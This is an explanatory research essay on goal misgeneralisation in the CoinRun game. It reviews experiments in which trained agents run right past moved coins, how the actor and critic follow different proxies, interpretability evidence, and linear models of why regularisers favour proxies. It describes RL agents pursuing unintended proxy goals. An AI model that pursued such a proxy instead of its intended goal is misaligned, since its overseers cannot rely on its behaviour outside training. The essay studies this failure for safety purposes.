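None of the three regularisers improved on plain PPO here, although all three had helped on new levels in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments. The network had seen only one background, and the random layer builds in the assumption that backgrounds are irrelevant, while a weight penalty and dropout do not. However, the route to the coin was the same throughout, so the agents could succeed without learning to recognise the coin.

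In a larger experiment, agents trained on 500 levels with half of CoinRun's visual themes and were tested on 1,000 different levels with the other half. Agents with Cutout reached the coin in 39.8 per cent of the test levels, and agents with the random layer in 58.7 per cent. The random layer also beat ordinary domain randomisation in two other tasks. In a three-dimensional maze, plain PPO scored 55.4 after training with one visual style and 218.3 with sixteen, while an agent with the random layer scored 358.2 with one. In a task where a simulated robot had to lift a block, the scores were 59.2 with one style, 168.8 with twenty-five, and 356.8 with one style and the random layer.

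### What each method assumes

When a program generates a new level, the game determines whether the agent's actions earn a reward there. Image augmentation instead alters what the agent sees and keeps the original action and reward, without checking them against the game. This is valid only if the alteration would not have changed the right action.

Cutout assumes that the right action does not depend on what the rectangles cover. This is usually true when they cover a patch of sky, but not when they cover a saw just ahead. The random layer assumes that a policy can play well from shapes and positions, without colours or fine textures. Neither method allows for the coin being somewhere else. The table compares how cutout, the random layer and extra levels from the original generator affect features that accompany success in CoinRun.

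| What accompanies success in training | More levels | Cutout | Random layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular route | No longer reliable | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| A small background detail | Less reliable | Less reliable | Less reliable |
| The colours and textures of the training themes | Unaffected | Mostly unaffected | No longer reliable |
| The right-hand end of the level | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

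If a rectangle covers the coin, the wall beside it may still be visible, and the agent still receives the reward. Covering parts of the picture may therefore teach the network to use both the coin and the wall as signs of success, without showing it which one earns the reward.

Lee and colleagues used photographs to show the value of breaking the correlation that misleads a classifier. They trained classifiers on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested them on dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary classifier was 95.0 per cent accurate on the training photographs but only 40.3 per cent accurate on the test photographs, because it had largely learned to judge by brightness. Cutout raised test accuracy only to 41.2 per cent, while removing colour raised it to 70.9 per cent. The random layer, which alters brightness, raised it to 84.4 per cent.

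In another experiment, Lee and colleagues modified CoinRun so that the agent had to collect a gold coin and avoid a silver one. The agent did well, including on new backgrounds, even though the random layer scrambles colours. Lee and colleagues explain that it can use other factors, such as location, and they present the result as evidence that the method applies widely. But the map layout was the same in training and testing, so location alone was enough to identify the gold coin. By making colour unreliable, the random layer may have pushed the agent towards using location as a proxy. Lee and colleagues did not report a test with the two coins swapped, in which an agent that relied on location would have collected the silver one.

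### Looking inside a CoinRun network

Scores on new levels don't show which objects a network responds to. To find out, researchers in 2020 examined a network that had trained on CoinRun for about two billion steps and failed only about one level in 200. They focused on the critic's estimate, which in CoinRun amounts to the probability of reaching the coin, slightly discounted for delay.

Their method, called attribution, divides this estimate among the units of a hidden layer. It raises the layer's activity in steps from zero to its actual level and adds up how much each unit changes the estimate. A second program groups units that tend to contribute together. To label a group, the researchers looked at the game pictures that activated it most strongly. They found groups that responded to coins, saws and enemies moving in either direction. Coins generally raised the estimate and obstacles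 lowered it.

To check the labels, the researchers changed the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use a chosen group. Removing the group for saws raised deaths from saws from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, while the agent's other failures hardly changed. Removing the group for enemies moving left raised deaths from those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. These results are good evidence that the network used the two groups to avoid obstacles. The researchers did not report a similar edit for the coin, so there is no equivalent evidence that the agent used the coin group to decide where to go.

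Attribution can't easily settle that question in ordinary CoinRun, because a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall. Both give the same result in every training level. The researchers used this example to explain why some attributions had an unexpected sign. For the same reason, networks that all give the coin a positive contribution could behave very differently once the coin and the wall are apart.

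### The diversity hypothesis

The same researchers could interpret the network's features only if it had trained on many levels. In a network that had trained on just 100, the critic's estimate rose smoothly over each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and the features it used for this focused on irrelevant background objects. The researchers proposed a "diversity hypothesis", that a network usually develops interpretable features of a given kind, such as object detectors, if and only if its training levels vary enough in that respect. CoinRun varies the arrangement of its objects, and the interpretable features detected objects. The game has few visual patterns and its rules never change, and the researchers could make little sense of the features that dealt with patterns or rules.

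The argument for the "only if" half of the hypothesis is similar to the one about memorised routes. A network that can earn reward by recognising individual levels does not need a general detector for saws. The researchers did not expect the "if" half to hold strictly, because a network also does not need to detect something that varies but doesn't matter for the task.

To measure the effect, they trained two networks for each of seven different numbers of training levels. Two of the researchers then independently judged whether each of eight features per network was interpretable, based on how consistently it picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the critic made sense. The figures below are averages over both networks and, for interpretability, both judges.

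| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Interpretability rises with the number of training levels, but only above 1,000, and it keeps rising after most of the generalisation gap has closed. The ratings were subjective, and for one network trained on 100 levels, one judge rated 52.5 per cent of features interpretable while the other rated 8.75 per cent. The judges could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven.

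Nobody seems to have tested it directly since, for instance by repeating the ratings with blinded judges or in other games. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the closest follow-up, applied the same tools to levels where the coin had been moved and found that the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. Several groups of units now responded to coins instead of a single group, some in combination with saws or coloured ground. In one episode followed from start to finish, the estimate reacted far more strongly to the approaching right-hand wall than to the coin.

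These results suggest that the apparent coin detector depended partly on where coins usually are. They are not conclusive, as one of the tools' developers explained in a comment below the post. The network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the new levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the squares showing the character's speed, so the pictures differed from those used in training in more ways than intended. jbkjr and Langosco also used the new levels to choose which groups of units to display, so a group for coins might still have existed but contributed too little to be chosen.

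In a separate project, researchers trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward rather than to play the game. The networks had low error on test data but badly mispredicted reward in unfamiliar situations, and interpretability tools did not clearly show what the networks were computing.

### Generalising from a single setting

More recent work shows that an agent can sometimes do without many training settings if something else supplies the missing information. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, call generalisation from a few settings without added structure or prior knowledge "an impossible problem". They use "context" to mean a set of numbers that describes one version of a task, such as the strength of gravity or a simulated animal's target speed. They train in one context and assume that the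 agent knows how small changes in those numbers would affect the next state and the reward.

The program can then convert recorded experience into approximate experience from a nearby context. In the simplest of their test environments, reduced here to one dimension, an action a moves the agent from position s to s′ = s + a + c and earns a reward of s′ × c, where c is the context. Suppose c is 0.5 and the agent moves to 1, earning a reward of 0.5. If c were 0.6, the same action would move the agent to 1.1 and earn 0.66. The method shifts the recorded position by 0.1 and adds 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 to the reward, giving 0.65. The error of 0.01 is the square of the change in c. Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in estimated returns also grows with the square of the change, as long as the task is smooth enough.

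In their tests, this method usually did about as well as training in nearby contexts, and better than training in one context without it. But ordinary training worked best when a simulated cheetah had to run much faster than in training.

CoinRun violates the method's assumptions because its reward jumps from 0 to 10 when the character touches the coin. Even in a smoother version of the game, the method would need information about how the reward changes as the coin moves, which ordinary CoinRun levels never provide.

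*Witness* (2026) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning on fixed levels of puzzle games also improved on other boards with the same rules. The gap between familiar and new boards did not grow with training. The paper concludes that it can focus on varying the rules and need not vary the boards. In CoinRun, by contrast, agents trained on 100 levels failed about a third of new ones, so a number of levels that is enough for one game and training setup may not be enough for another.

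### When the coins are scattered

The CoinRun-Platforms variant places several coins at random, which breaks the correlation that adding more CoinRun levels leaves intact. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. An agent that only ran to the right would get the coins it happened to touch and usually miss the bonus. Because the agents have to explore large levels, Cobbe and colleagues gave them a memory and trained them for two billion steps. The table shows average scores over three runs.

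| Training levels | Training levels, score | Unseen levels, score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

Above 1,600 training levels, scores on both training and unseen levels rise as more levels are added, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set usually lowers the training score. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to teach skills that help with the harder ones. Training had still not finished after two billion steps. With unlimited levels, the score levelled off at about 20 after roughly six billion steps.

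Even when the coins are scattered, they always lie on platforms, so an agent that visited every platform would collect them all, given enough time. Cobbe and colleagues did not test whether their agents looked for coins or simply explored.

"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" found that overfitting lasts up to about 4,000 training levels in CoinRun-Platforms, roughly the same number at which the worst overfitting ends for Nature-CNN in ordinary CoinRun. The number of levels therefore does not indicate which features vary independently. Over 4,000 levels, an agent sees thousands of coins that running right would miss in CoinRun-Platforms, but none in ordinary CoinRun.

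## What a trained agent does when the coin is moved

Langosco and colleagues released their moved-coin experiment in 2021 and published it in 2022. They trained their agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 ordinary levels. They then tested the agents, without further training, on levels with the coin at a random spot.

Agents trained with different random seeds have run past the coin to the end of the level. They trained for only about 2,000 time steps on each level, so memorised routes are an unlikely explanation. The network that researchers examined in 2020, which appeared to have a coin detector, also ran past moved coins. Shah and colleagues describe their videos of this behaviour as cherry-picked, so the videos show that it happens but not how often.

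### Coins collected by accident

A coin placed partway through a level often lies on the route to the end, so an agent that only runs right will collect many coins without aiming for them. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the coin invisible in their baseline and counted how often a policy still touched its location. If an agent misses the visible coin as often as this baseline misses the invisible one, seeing the coin makes no difference to the agent.

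Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than the baseline, so they may not have ignored it completely. A weak attraction to coins would produce this result, but so would any change in the character's path near a coin, for instance if the network responded to the coin as if it were something to land on.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment before testing their own training method. They used the same numbers of training levels and time steps, and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline script that randomly switched between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down.

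With 50,000 levels, a difference of 3.63 percentage points is much too large to be due to the choice of test levels, but it is poor evidence that the agent was drawn to the coin, because the agent and the script also differ in skill. The script does nothing to avoid monsters or lava and can get stuck, so it often fails to reach coins further along. If both touched the same share of the coins they passed, the whole difference could be explained by the agent passing about 6.5 per cent more coins than the script. Armstrong and colleagues consider better survival a plausible explanation. They also observed that the agent did not seek out the coin. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it.

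Skill could also make the agent touch fewer coins, since a well-timed jump may carry it over a coin that the script would hit by accident. The difference of 3.63 points therefore does not measure the coin's influence, and any real attraction could be larger or smaller.

The two baselines are not interchangeable, because making the coin invisible hides it from the player but can leave the player's skill unchanged, while the script changes both whether the player sees the coin and how skilled it is. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ considerably from those of the original experiment, and that one of its authors confirmed to them that the experiment had used a different baseline.

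### What the critic responds to

Langosco and colleagues then compared the critic's average estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

If the critic had learned to associate the coin with reward, its estimates should have been clearly higher when a coin was visible, and on average they were not. The coin may still have raised the estimate in some pictures and lowered it in others, since opposite effects can cancel out in an average. The critic's estimates were accurate in training because being at the end of a level always meant that a reward was close.

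### A wall the character can pass through

The critic's high estimates at the end might mean that the agent was heading for the end wall. Ordinary levels can't confirm this, because an agent that only keeps moving right also ends up at the wall and stays there. Langosco and colleagues therefore changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it.

The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall but had not yet passed through it. In a typical episode, the peak came around time step 35. In all 114 episodes in which the character reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If the actor had followed the same proxy as the critic, the character should have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing through it.

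The actor and critic can differ in this way because the critic influences the actor only during training, through the advantages. As the character nears the end of a level, the critic's estimate rises, and the actions that brought the character closer get credit. In training, those actions always moved it right, so the actor could earn all of this credit by learning to move right, without learning where that led. Langosco and colleagues call the result "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They also point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. Examining the critic is therefore not enough to establish what an agent will do.

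The test is limited because neither part of the network had seen the area beyond an end wall in training. An actor with the rule "approach any wall ahead, and otherwise go right" would also have passed through, because the wall is still ahead at the moment of contact. The result rules out an actor that stops at the wall or returns to it, but does not show that walls have no effect on the actor.

### Looking for the coin inside the network

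Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly the critic's estimate responds to a small change in each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, in ordinary levels and in levels with a moved coin. Enemies, saws and the coin stood out occasionally.

These maps are weaker evidence than the comparison of 950 pictures. The researchers scaled each map by its own strongest pixel, so a map shows how much each part of a picture matters relative to the other parts. They also ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, because the signs were hard to interpret. Saws, for example, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. They conclude that the wall seems to matter more to the critic than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat. The maps trace the critic's estimate, so they are not direct evidence about the actor.

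Removing an object is a more direct test of whether the network uses it. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) did this with saws, using the network that had the apparent coin detector. The agent died from saws in 32.20 per cent of levels when they were invisible, whereas removing the group of units for saws had raised such deaths to only 12.76 per cent. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting saws, which the attribution method had not found. A coin could likewise influence a network through units that nobody has labelled as a coin detector.

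More recently, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun and let it ask for help in levels with moved coins. The helper was a second agent trained on such levels. In one set of tests, the first agent asked for help whenever its uncertainty, measured from its action probabilities, exceeded a threshold set from its training levels. It asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it came across the coin partway through a level.

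Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may ask for help at the wall because it finds no coin there. But training episodes ended as soon as the character touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent had little experience of standing there. Its uncertainty could come from the missing coin or simply from the unfamiliar situation.

They then trained two controllers, on levels with moved coins, to decide at each time step whether the original agent or the helper should act. One controller received the game image, and the other received only the activations of the original agent's second-to-last layer.

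| What the controller saw | Helper acts, coin present | Helper acts, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The game picture | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| The original agent's second-to-last layer | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The controller that saw the picture called the helper when the coin appeared, while the other called the helper near ledges, apparently regardless of the coin. Trinh and colleagues infer that the original agent does not represent the coin internally at all.

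This inference is indirect, because coins often lay on ledges in these levels and the second controller may not have needed to detect them. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to detect the coin from the layer's activity. The finding is also compatible with the earlier one, because a network may detect the coin in an early layer and discard the information before it chooses an action. Hilton and colleagues found their coin detector in the third of five convolutional layers, well before the layer Trinh and colleagues examined.

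### Right, wall or coin

The table compares these observations with three descriptions of what the agent learned. "Conflicts" means that the observation would be unexpected if the description were correct.

| Observation | Go right | Go to the end wall | Go to the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent collects the coin at the end of an ordinary level | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The agent runs past a coin in mid-level | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
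| The actor moves through the end wall and continues | Fits | Conflicts | No evidence either way |
| The critic's estimate is highest just before the wall | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts |
| The critic's estimate hardly changes when a coin is in view | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |

"Go right" best describes the actor, and "go to the end wall" best describes the critic. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the learned goal as "go to the end of the level", which is accurate for levels with a solid wall, where the end is as far right as the character can go. However, the actor's behaviour with a permeable wall shows that reaching the end is not its goal.

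Some missed coins are weaker evidence than others against the idea that an agent has learned to "go to the coin". Hilton and colleagues note that coins never appear in the left half of the picture in ordinary CoinRun. An agent that had learned to approach coins would have practised approaching them only from the left, and might not turn back for one behind it. Langosco and colleagues' agents also had no memory and saw one picture at a time, so a coin that had left the picture could no longer affect them. The agent that jumped against the wall with the coin behind it is therefore a weaker example than the agent in one of Trinh and colleagues' illustrations, which jumps over a coin directly ahead.

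### Whether a habit counts as a goal

Langosco and colleagues use the word "goal" for behaviour that appears to optimise something, which need not be a place or an object. Moving as far right as possible can count. But an actor that has only learned to press "right" and jump over obstacles may seem to have a mechanical habit rather than a goal, so they use a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) to distinguish the two.

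Orseau and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems by their mechanism and others by their aims. They call a system a device if a rule linking its inputs to its outputs describes it better, and an agent if a goal does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays the board game Go, only reacts to positions, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

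To make the comparison exact, one calculates how probable the observed path τ is under each kind of explanation:

p_agt(τ) = sum over goals R of (prior weight of R) × p(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = sum over rules d of (prior weight of d) × p(τ | d)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing goal R would take the path, allowing for some mistakes, and p(τ | d) is the probability that a system following rule d would take it. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

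p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Orseau and colleagues tested whether a path through a small grid world was better explained by an agent with four balloons as possible goals or by a device that chose each move from the kind of square ahead and the previous move. A path leading straight to a balloon was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. A detour of 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent's path. But a path that turned at every wall counted as a device's, although an observer might be tempted to say that whatever was moving wanted to avoid walls.

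Langosco and colleagues applied the same calculation to a 20-by-20 grid, with every accessible square as a possible goal. In the table, a lower number in the middle columns means the explanation fits the path better.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest way to a goal that is always in one place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest way to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
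| Random steps, except along one memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest way to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation classifies the path to the coin's old place as an agent's. Since that path also earns little reward, it meets the definition of goal misgeneralisation. The path with random steps earns little reward too, but counts as a failure of capability.

This answers the objection in principle, but not for CoinRun. A program, not a trained network, generated the paths in the table to match the four descriptions. The result also depends on which goals and rules the calculation includes and how much prior weight each gets. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective.

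A mechanical rule can easily explain why the CoinRun agent keeps going right, but a short rule that predicts when it will jump, wait or step down as saws and enemies come near is harder to find. The goal "get as far right as possible without dying" predicts much of this, so the case for calling the behaviour goal-directed rests mainly on how the agent handles obstacles.

Later measures do not settle the matter either. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better a given goal predicts behaviour than random choice does. In its example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores the maximum of 0.69. Because the comparison is with random choice, a rigid habit of pressing "right" would also score highly for the goal of moving right.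 *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) is closer to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. It divides a policy's probability under a more goal-directed way of generating policies by its probability under a less goal-directed one.

Researchers can also score the proxy directly, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in 2025 for agents in other games. They recorded each agent's true reward and how well it achieved the proxy, which they never used in training. They also tested the agents on non-distinguishing levels. A low reward and a high proxy score indicate that the agent is capable but pursuing the wrong goal. In a game that rewards opening chests with keys, no distinguishing level had more than three chests within reach, so an agent that carried more than three keys was probably giving too much priority to collecting them.

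Even when it is justified to say that a trained network has goals, it may have more than one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes agents trained to find cheese in mazes, and *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examines one that had always found the cheese in the top right five-by-five squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, this agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Several channels in its last convolutional layer, each the output of one filter, pushed it in particular directions. One pushed it upwards, sometimes towards the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. When the cheese was at the bottom right, the agent found it in 40 per cent of 1,000 mazes, and in 52 per cent after the researcher set that channel to zero. "Going to the corner" thus summarises several influences that sometimes pushed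 the agent in different directions. The CoinRun agent acted more consistently, though its actor and critic followed different proxies.

### What the training settings leave untested

The published settings for the CoinRun agents include the usual small entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 0.01, but list no weight penalty or dropout. The experiment therefore did not test whether either would have made the agents more likely to follow the coin.

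## Whether a penalty on complexity favours the coin or the proxy

When the coin lies at the end of every training level, a policy that follows the coin and one that runs right can earn the same return, which leaves the choice to the penalty. If C is the cost that the penalty charges for, such as the sum of the squared weights, the advantage of following the coin over running right is

λ × (C of running right − C of following the coin).

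The penalty favours whichever policy scores lower on the complexity measure. Doubling the penalty's weight, λ, doubles the difference between the two policies' penalties but can't reverse it, at least until the penalty becomes so strong that the agent plays badly.

Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation "unavoidable" in CoinRun if the training method's inductive biases don't match the intended behaviour. They expected many proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because a proxy uses simpler features or because it gives the agent something to pursue more often than the reward does.

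### A linear example

This calculation is an illustration made for this text, not a published model of CoinRun. It replaces the game with a single decision and the network with two weights. The correct response c is +1 or −1, equally often. One input is the coin signal, which always equals c. The other is the proxy signal p, which equals kc except in a share α of cases, where its sign is random. Here k is the proxy's strength relative to the coin signal and crudely represents salience. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so the two signals disagree in α/2 of all cases. Similarly, a randomly placed coin in CoinRun sometimes still lies on the way to the end.

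The response is w_c·c + w_p·p, and training minimises

E[(c − w_c·c − w_p·p)²] + λ(w_c² + w_p²),

where E means the average over all cases. The averages needed are E[c²] = 1, E[p²] = k² and E[cp] = k(1 − α). At the minimum both slopes are zero, which gives

(1 + λ) × w_c + k(1 − α) × w_p = 1,

k(1 − α) × w_c + (k² + λ) × w_p = k(1 − α).

The solution is

w_c = (λ + k²(2α − α²)) / D and w_p = k(1 − α)λ / D,

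where D is the same positive number in both. The coin signal moves the response by w_c and the proxy signal moves it by k × w_p, so the proxy's pull relative to the coin's is

k²(1 − α)λ / (λ + k²(2α − α²)).

If α is 0, this ratio is k² for every positive λ, so with k at 3 the proxy contributes nine times as much to the response as the coin. This is because the proxy needs a smaller weight, and so a smaller penalty, to produce the same response. Responding to the coin alone takes a weight of 1, with a penalty of 1, while responding to the proxy alone takes a weight of 1/3, with a penalty of 1/9. The solution with the lowest penalty uses both, with weights of 0.1 for the coin and 0.3 for the proxy and a total penalty of 0.1. If the signals disagree in a test, the response is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 when it should be +1.

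The table gives the ratio for k = 3. The coin wins where the ratio is below 1.

| α | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2% | 0.24 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

The coin wins once α exceeds about 0.44 per cent with λ at 0.01, 4.3 per cent with λ at 0.1, and 33 per cent with λ at 1. For small α the threshold is roughly λ(k² − 1)/(2k²), so ten times the penalty requires about ten times as many cases in which the proxy is unreliable. Those cases are the only evidence against the proxy, and the penalty reduces their effect. (The values of λ used in CoinRun can't be put into this formula, because they belong to a different loss and to a network with far more weights.)

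With k below 1, the result is the opposite. If k is 1/3, the proxy has one ninth of the coin's pull when α is 0, and never more than that for any α or λ. A developer who happened to train in such an environment would get the intended behaviour from a weight penalty, even though no training case distinguished the two signals.

The preference remains when the penalty is removed. With λ and α both at 0, infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly, but gradient descent that starts with both weights at 0 always changes w_p by k times as much as w_c. When k is 3, it therefore ends at w_c = 0.1 and w_p = 0.3, the same solution that a very weak penalty gives.

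*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses the general problem with many inputs. It finds that a model's reliance on a misleading feature depends on the strength of the penalty, on how much that feature varies, and on how much of its variation the intended feature can't predict. In the example, this unpredicted part is k²(2α − α²), the term that limits reliance on the proxy. The paper also proves that a certain type of large non-linear model behaves like linear regression with an effective penalty that depends on the model's size. A developer can therefore change the effective penalty by enlarging the model, without changing λ.

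### Dropout in the same example

Dropout does not favour the stronger signal in this way. Suppose training silences each input with probability d and scales up the rest, as described for hidden units earlier. Averaging over the random silencing adds

d/(1 − d) × (w_c² + k²w_p²)

to the squared error. Each signal now costs the square of its contribution to the response, not the square of its weight, and the proxy loses the advantage of needing a smaller weight. The ratio becomes

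(1 − α)m / (m + 2α − α²), where m = d/(1 − d).

At α = 0 the ratio is 1 for any k, so the coin and the proxy influence the response equally, and the response is zero when they disagree. At any higher α the coin has more influence. With d at 0.1 and α at 2 per cent, the ratio is about 0.72.

Dropout therefore looks better than a weight penalty when the proxy is the stronger signal, and worse when the coin is. But this result assumes one input per signal. If nine units respond to the end of the level and one responds to the coin, dropout at α = 0 spreads the response evenly over the ten units, and the end of the level again has nine times the coin's influence. In a real network, training determines how many units respond to each.

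### What the example leaves out

In the example, the correct response is equally often +1 and −1, so the network has to use its input. In ordinary CoinRun, the correct direction is to the right in every level. The last layer of a policy network usually includes a constant for each action, which raises or lowers that action's probability whatever the picture contains. If c is always +1 and the constant carries no penalty, the solution with the lowest penalty sets the constant to 1 and both weights to 0, so the coin has no influence. If the penalty does cover the constant, then for k = 3 and α = 0 the constant, the coin and the proxy contribute in the proportion 1 : 1 : 9.

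jbkjr and Langosco proposed something similar in 2021. They suggested that the agent prefers running right because the policy is simple in terms of its actions, and not because the end of the level is a simple thing to see. This agrees with the later finding that the actor keeps moving right after it has passed through the end wall.

A deep network also has to construct its features, and some take more construction than others. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network whose correct answer is the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is yes if exactly one of them is on, so neither input is useful alone. The training data also contains a misleading feature that the network can use directly. The paper proves that this feature competes with the correct one and eventually suppresses it, and that it inevitably dominates when its correlation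 with the correct answer is as strong as possible. In the linear example, by contrast, both signals keep a fixed share. Following a coin resembles the exclusive-or in one respect, since the correct move depends on where the coin is in relation to the character and the platforms between them, whereas heading right depends on no such relation. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the theorem covers classification with a small network.

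The example also omits exploration. Its cases arrive in the same proportions whatever the weights are, but an agent's behaviour determines what it experiences. An agent that runs right will touch many moved coins by accident and earn the full reward, so even levels with moved coins partly reward running right. When it misses a coin, it gets no reward and does not experience what turning back would have earned. Both effects suggest that an agent would need more distinguishing levels than a formula for fixed data implies.

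An informal post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, gives a different reason to expect simple goals. A goal that takes fewer parameters to specify leaves more of them free. In a space of three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves a line, and gradient descent is more likely to run into a surface than a line. For CoinRun, the post treats "go to the end of the level" as simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". That comparison is slanted, because the longer goal contains the shorter one. A policy that followed the coin would need only "go to the coin", and it is much less obvious that this takes more parameters than "go to the end".

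A reader of the post objected that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how much of the network's capacity each solution uses. One of the post's examples fits this objection. An agent was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. It first followed the simple rule of chopping every tree it could, but later learned to chop only when more than six remained, because the simple rule earned less reward in that environment.

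### The price of information

Under an information bottleneck, the penalty depends on how much information about the picture the policy needs. Tripling the strength of a signal does not change how much information it carries, so k has no direct effect on the penalty.

Both CoinRun policies have to detect saws, gaps and enemies. A policy that heads right needs little other information, but one that follows the coin must also detect whether a coin is in view and where it is. In ordinary levels this extra information never changes the best direction, so any penalty on information favours discarding it. The critic is a partial exception, because its estimate should rise as the agent nears the reward. In the design of Igl and colleagues, the critic and the actor share the same code, so the code has to contain some sign that the end is close, which the wall could provide as well as the coin.

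Once some levels distinguish the two policies, ignoring the coin has a cost. Let L be the average return that an agent loses per distinguishing level by ignoring the coin, and let X be the extra information needed to follow it, added up over a level and averaged over all training levels. Information about the coin is worth keeping only if

α × L > β_IB × X.

This calculation is also a rough illustration. In the 2023 test by Armstrong and colleagues, the agent missed the coin in about 41 per cent of levels with moved coins. At 10 points per coin, it lost about 4 points per level compared with an agent that always reaches the coin. Suppose the code marks a visible coin with one number that uses 3.8 nats, and that a coin is visible in ten pictures per level. (A nat is a unit of information; the answer to a yes-or-no question contains 0.69 nats if both answers are equally likely.) X is then 38.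 With a penalty of 0.001 points per nat, α must exceed about 1 per cent; with a penalty ten times as large, it must exceed about 10 per cent. As with the weight penalty, the required share grows roughly in proportion to the strength of the regulariser. The penalty that Igl and colleagues used can't be put directly into this calculation, because their program applies it to each picture separately and counts reward through advantages.

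X depends on the code as well as the game. A code that marked only coins in unusual places would carry no information in ordinary levels, so its average penalty would fall in proportion to α. α then cancels from the condition, leaving L > β_IB × 38, which L = 4 points easily satisfies at either value of β_IB. Rare levels would therefore be enough in principle, but the network would have to learn to tell coins in unusual places from the rest, and it could learn this only from the rare levels themselves. At α = 0, neither code would add enough reward to offset its penalty.

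Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related result that needs no penalty. If training only gets close to the highest possible average reward, the proxy can survive whenever distinguishing levels are rare enough. The proxy falls short of the maximum by α × L, so it can remain if training may stop that far from the maximum. A penalty on information increases the shortfall at which the proxy can survive.

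The inequality also makes more precise a suggestion from adamShimi's comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post. He said that running to the top right corner of a maze seems much more complex than always moving right. He suggested that the smaller the difference in complexity between the proxy and the intended goal, the fewer well-chosen examples might be needed to correct the agent. He also noted that CoinRun does not obviously fit, since the difference there seems large but a few moved coins had a strong effect. One explanation would be a code that marks only unusual coins.

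Igl and colleagues wrote in 2019 that compression does not guarantee robustness when the data shift, but they considered this a reasonable assumption for most tasks, for example because the laws of physics stay the same. Moving the coin does not change CoinRun's physics, so the character jumps and falls as before, and the compressed features that help it survive remain valid. Their assumption can therefore hold while the agent runs past the coin.

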